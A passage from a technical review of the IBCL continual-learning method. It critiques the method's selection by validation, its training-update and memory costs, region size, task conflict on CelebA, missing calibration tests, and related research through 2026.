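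Taking the best of ten samples also favors IBCL over the Bayesian baseline if IBCL's samples vary more, which is likely because they come from several tasks and three chains. For example, if two methods both averaged 80 percent accuracy, with standard deviations of 2 and 6 points between samples, their best of ten would average about 83 and 89 percent, respectively. The mean curves avoid this problem, but the paper states no margins for them.

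Some networks in the region perform badly, so a real service would need old validation data to find the good ones. On Split CIFAR-100, the validation set has 200 images per task, four times as many as the rehearsal methods store.

A simple alternative would be to average the predictions of the ten networks, as BNNs normally do. This needs no validation data, but *IBCL* does not report how accurate the averaged predictions are.

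### Training cost and memory

The clearest result is the saving in training when there are many users. Lu and colleagues count batch updates, the number of times that training adjusts the weights. Let $n$ be the number of training examples for the current task, $m$ the number of stored examples per earlier task and $i$ the number of tasks so far. With $N$ preferences, $e$ passes through the data and batches of size $b$, the costs are

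$$\text{rehearsal: } N\,\big(n + (i-1)\,m\big)\,\frac{e}{b}, \qquad \text{IBCL: } 3\,n\,\frac{e}{b}$$

The table gives the number of updates at the last task of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rehearsal, ten preferences | Rehearsal, per preference | IBCL | L2P | IBCL is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 99,747 | 9,975 | 28,614 | 9,538 | 3 preferences |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 19,532 | 1,953 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 2 preferences |
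| TinyImageNet | 13,594 | 1,359 | 2,814 | 938 | 3 preferences |
| 20 Newsgroups | 35,313 | 3,531 | 8,721 | 2,907 | 3 preferences |

On CelebA, IBCL needs 28,614 updates regardless of the number of preferences. Rehearsal needs 19,949 for two preferences and 29,924 for three, so IBCL needs fewer updates from the third preference onward. For a thousand users with one preference each, rehearsal would need nearly 10 million updates.

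The CelebA update counts do not match the stated setup. Ten passes through 162,770 images in batches of 64 take about 25,400 updates per network, whereas the reported 9,538 corresponds to about 61,000 images. With the full dataset, IBCL would still need fewer updates from the third preference onward.

IBCL compares less favorably on memory. It stores 197,382 numbers for three new distributions per task, before any discards. Rehearsal can store each example as 512 numbers, so 50 examples take up 25,600. The memory IBCL uses would hold about 385 examples per task, nearly half of the training data on Split CIFAR-100. A comparison at equal memory would therefore give the rehearsal methods far more old data than they had. The experiments also lack a network trained on the full data from every task, with the tasks weighted as the user specifies, which would show how close each method comes to the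 best achievable trade-off.

### Region size and the discard threshold

Lu and colleagues also varied the size of the region by changing $\alpha$, with smaller values giving larger regions. For the first two tasks of 20 Newsgroups, they used five preference vectors from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1) and sampled 200 networks from each region at three values of $\alpha$. Smaller values produced networks closer to the best trade-offs. Performance also fell as $\alpha$ increased with random preferences over all five tasks.

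One likely reason is that a small region can leave out an entire task. In the earlier example with two opposite means, IBCL stored distributions centered on 1.96 and 0. For a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 75 percent region contains only values around 1.96, while the 99 percent region also includes values around 0.

In its section on limitations, *IBCL* recommends shrinking the region to avoid poor networks and cites these same tests, even though smaller regions did worse in them. The earlier version's advice to check samples on validation data fits the evidence better.

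The two-task test also picked the best network without using the user's preferences. It chose the network with the highest square root of the summed squared accuracies. This measure favors lopsided results, so accuracies of 100 and 60 percent score higher than 80 and 80. A user who cared mostly about the second task would prefer the balanced network.

The other test varied $d$, the distance threshold below which IBCL discards a new posterior. Higher thresholds saved memory but lowered accuracy. On 20 Newsgroups, memory grew by the same amount with thresholds of 0.002 and 0.005, so small changes do not always matter. The earlier version suggests calculating the distances between all the stored distributions and setting $d$ so that a tenth of those distances fall below it.

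### Conflict in the face tasks

In three of the benchmarks, the tasks hardly conflict. Deciding whether an image shows an animal solves every task in Split CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and deciding whether a text is about computers solves every task in 20 Newsgroups. One network can learn all the tasks in a series, and learning to tell beavers from buses may help it tell fish from bicycles. This makes backward transfer near or above zero much easier to achieve than it would be with contradictory tasks.

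CelebA is a real case of task conflict, although Lu and colleagues do not present it as one. All 15 tasks use the same photographs and differ only in their labels. The attributes include black hair and blond hair, so for a black-haired person the correct answer is "yes" in one task and "no" in the other. The network has one output and does not receive the task's identity, so it gives the same answer both times and must be wrong in one of the two tasks. For a user who values these two tasks equally, no single network can score above 50 percent on such faces.

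A network can still reach high accuracy on CelebA without resolving the conflict, because attributes such as baldness are uncommon and always predicting "no" would often be right. A fair test would report accuracy separately for faces whose labels differ between tasks. Variational continual learning lost its advantage in backward transfer earliest on CelebA, as one would expect if keeping the old posteriors helps when tasks conflict. But this is only one benchmark, and the two methods also differ in how they use old data.

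Lu and colleagues did not measure the distances between the stored distributions, so the experiments do not show whether IBCL's credal set widens when tasks conflict. CelebA would be well suited to testing this. One could compute the range of predictions across the stored distributions for each face, then compare the ranges for faces whose labels agree between tasks with those for faces whose labels differ.

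Lu and colleagues also did not measure calibration, meaning whether answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. A network can become more accurate and still be badly overconfident, so the accuracy curves don't measure the problem that credal sets are supposed to address. They attribute IBCL's performance to its theoretical guarantee, but accuracy does not test that either, because the guarantee would hold for any distribution over the weights.

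### One prior or three

The experiments never compare IBCL using three priors with IBCL using one, so they do not show whether the "imprecise" part helps. With only one prior, IBCL would still store a different posterior for each task, and the user's preferences would still determine the mixture.

There is reason to expect little benefit from the extra priors. In the simple model with one unknown mean and noise variance 1, priors with standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 give posterior means of 8.0, 8.6 and 9.0 after a single measurement of 10. After 100 measurements averaging 10, the three means lie within 0.014 of each other, while each posterior has a standard deviation of 0.10. A neural network's posterior is more complicated, and three training runs with different priors may reach different solutions, but runs with a single prior and different random starting points could do the same.

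The extra priors triple the number of training updates. With one prior, IBCL would need 9,538 updates at the last CelebA task, slightly fewer than rehearsal needs for one user preference.

### Work since 2023

As of December 2026, there appear to be no independent replications of IBCL and no tests of credal continual learning on larger models. Lu and colleagues suggest that IBCL could produce customized versions of large language models, but they tested it only on a very small network. They also planned to combine IBCL with ProtoCL, which keeps a separate center for each class, and to replace the task-similarity assumption with a credal set for each task's data. Neither extension seems to have appeared.

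Later research addresses the same problems without credal sets. Lai and colleagues' 2025 method also serves many preferences without retraining, and is the most obvious candidate for a direct comparison with IBCL. *PMF-CL* (2026) deals with conflicting tasks. It starts from the observation that a learner can completely avoid forgetting if one setting of the weights is best for every task, but calls this a strong assumption. The black-hair and blond-hair tasks violate that assumption.

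Other researchers have improved the single posterior. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, use several earlier posteriors to constrain each update, so that an error in the latest posterior has less influence. IBCL also stores earlier posteriors, but each of its updates starts from only one. C2N's *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) describes a rule that scales each weight's learning by that weight's uncertainty, needs no task boundaries and gives epistemic uncertainty estimates for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The IBCL experiments don't test such detection.

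Long sequences may also be a problem for IBCL's chains. Cottart, Ballet and colleagues (2026), in *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, warn that posteriors with independent weights can saturate on long streams of changing data, which removes their epistemic uncertainty and stops further learning. Their networks have binary weights rather than Gaussian ones, but IBCL also treats the weights as independent and updates each chain once per task. If its posteriors became too narrow, later tasks could barely change them, and the program might discard the new posteriors as duplicates. The memory curve would then flatten, just as it would if the new tasks were similar to the old ones. Reporting the posterior standard deviations after each task would distinguish the two cases.
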